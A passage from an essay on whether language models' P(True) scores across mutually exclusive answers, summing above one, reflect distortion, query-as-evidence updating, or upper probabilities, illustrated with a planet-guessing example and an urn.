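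The main objection to the distortion reading is that it can explain any total, because a researcher can always assume a distortion that hides coherent credences. The scores don't show which distortion to assume. For Jupiter, dividing by the total gives a credence of 0.35, subtracting a constant gives 0.50, and shifting the log-odds gives 0.54. The model's choices could provide an independent check, as in Smolin and Wilder's experiment. But a question about a bet on Saturn also mentions Saturn, so it might produce the same distortion.

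#### Each query supplies different evidence

As Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest, someone mentioning a claim may be evidence for it. Suppose the model starts with credences of 0.54 for Jupiter, 0.23 for Saturn, and 0.115 each for Uranus and Neptune. Suppose it also expects people who propose a planet to be right 72% of the time and otherwise to pick any wrong planet with equal probability. By Bayes' rule, when someone proposes a planet, the model should raise its credence in that planet to 0.9 for Jupiter, 0.7 for Saturn, and 0.5 for Uranus or Neptune.

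These are the original planet scores, and they involve no incoherence. When someone proposes Saturn, the model gives Saturn 0.7 and splits the remaining 0.3 among the other three planets. The total of 2.6 is the sum of one number from each of four different distributions.

A constant lean towards "yes" would produce exactly the same scores as treating the question as evidence for the proposed answer, because both raise every option's log-odds by a fixed amount. To distinguish them, a researcher could tell the model that the proposed answer was drawn at random. That should remove the excess over one if it comes from trust in the person asking, but not if it comes from a preference for the word "yes".

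The idea could also explain why answers in the model's own turn score higher, since a model usually writes the answer it finds most probable. More generally, separate queries may be like questions put to different believers. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for probabilities. About half the variation in those probabilities depended on which reasoning the model had written. Andrews recommends giving the model the same role in every query of a coherence test, because it isn't clear that different roles should agree.

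Dragonevskiy raises the strongest objection, although it concerns the style of a question rather than the answer it proposes. Suppose half the writers of the training text assert a claim and half deny it, and each group tends to write in its own style. A model that predicts this text perfectly might give the claim a probability of 0.7 in one style and 0.3 in the other. Both numbers are correct as predictions about text, because style is evidence of which group is writing. But a user can choose either style, so the choice is no evidence about whether the claim is true. If these numbers were the model's prices for a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true, someone could buy the bet at 0.3 and sell it back at 0.7 for a sure gain of 0.4.

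Likewise, the proposals aren't evidence when a researcher proposes every option in turn.

#### The score is an upper probability

A score might instead measure how far an answer is from being ruled out, as an upper probability does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that some philosophers represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, because evidence is sometimes too limited to justify one exact probability. A claim's upper probability is the highest probability that any function in the set gives it, and its lower probability is the lowest. The upper probability equals one minus the lower probability of the claim's negation.

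Suppose an urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3, while the probabilities of drawing blue and yellow could each be anything from 0 to 2/3. The upper probabilities for the three colors sum to 1/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 5/3, and a rational person could hold them. Someone who knew nothing about the four planets could likewise give each an upper probability of 1, for a total of 4.

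The two classical arguments don't apply to upper probabilities. An upper probability of 0.7 means that the agent would sell the Saturn ticket for more than 0.7, not that it would pay 0.7 to buy one, so it isn't committed to buying all four tickets for 2.60. An upper probability also isn't an estimate of the truth, so squared error doesn't measure its accuracy. Dragonevskiy, drawing on the work of the statistician Peter Walley, notes that a set of lower and upper probabilities avoids a sure loss if at least one probability function fits between them.

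On this reading, a low score could rule an answer out, but the planet scores don't positively support any answer. Jupiter's probability could be anything from 0 to 0.9, because the other three planets could account for all of the probability.

Upper probabilities would explain why totals are often higher on questions a model gets wrong, since ignorance widens the range. They fit less well with the many wrong answers to which Qwen3-8B gave scores near zero. They also can't explain totals below one, because the upper probabilities of a complete set of answers must sum to at least one. Qwen3.8-27B's token scores for the three labels summed to less than one on average.

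The strongest objection is that nothing about P(True) makes the probability of "True" an upper probability. The probabilities of "True" and "False" sum to one within a query, so if 0.7 for "True" is the highest probability that Saturn is right, 0.3 for "False" must be the lowest probability that it is wrong. But the two replies are equal options in the prompt, and their probabilities enter the formula in the same way, so there is no reason to read one as a highest value and the other as a lowest.
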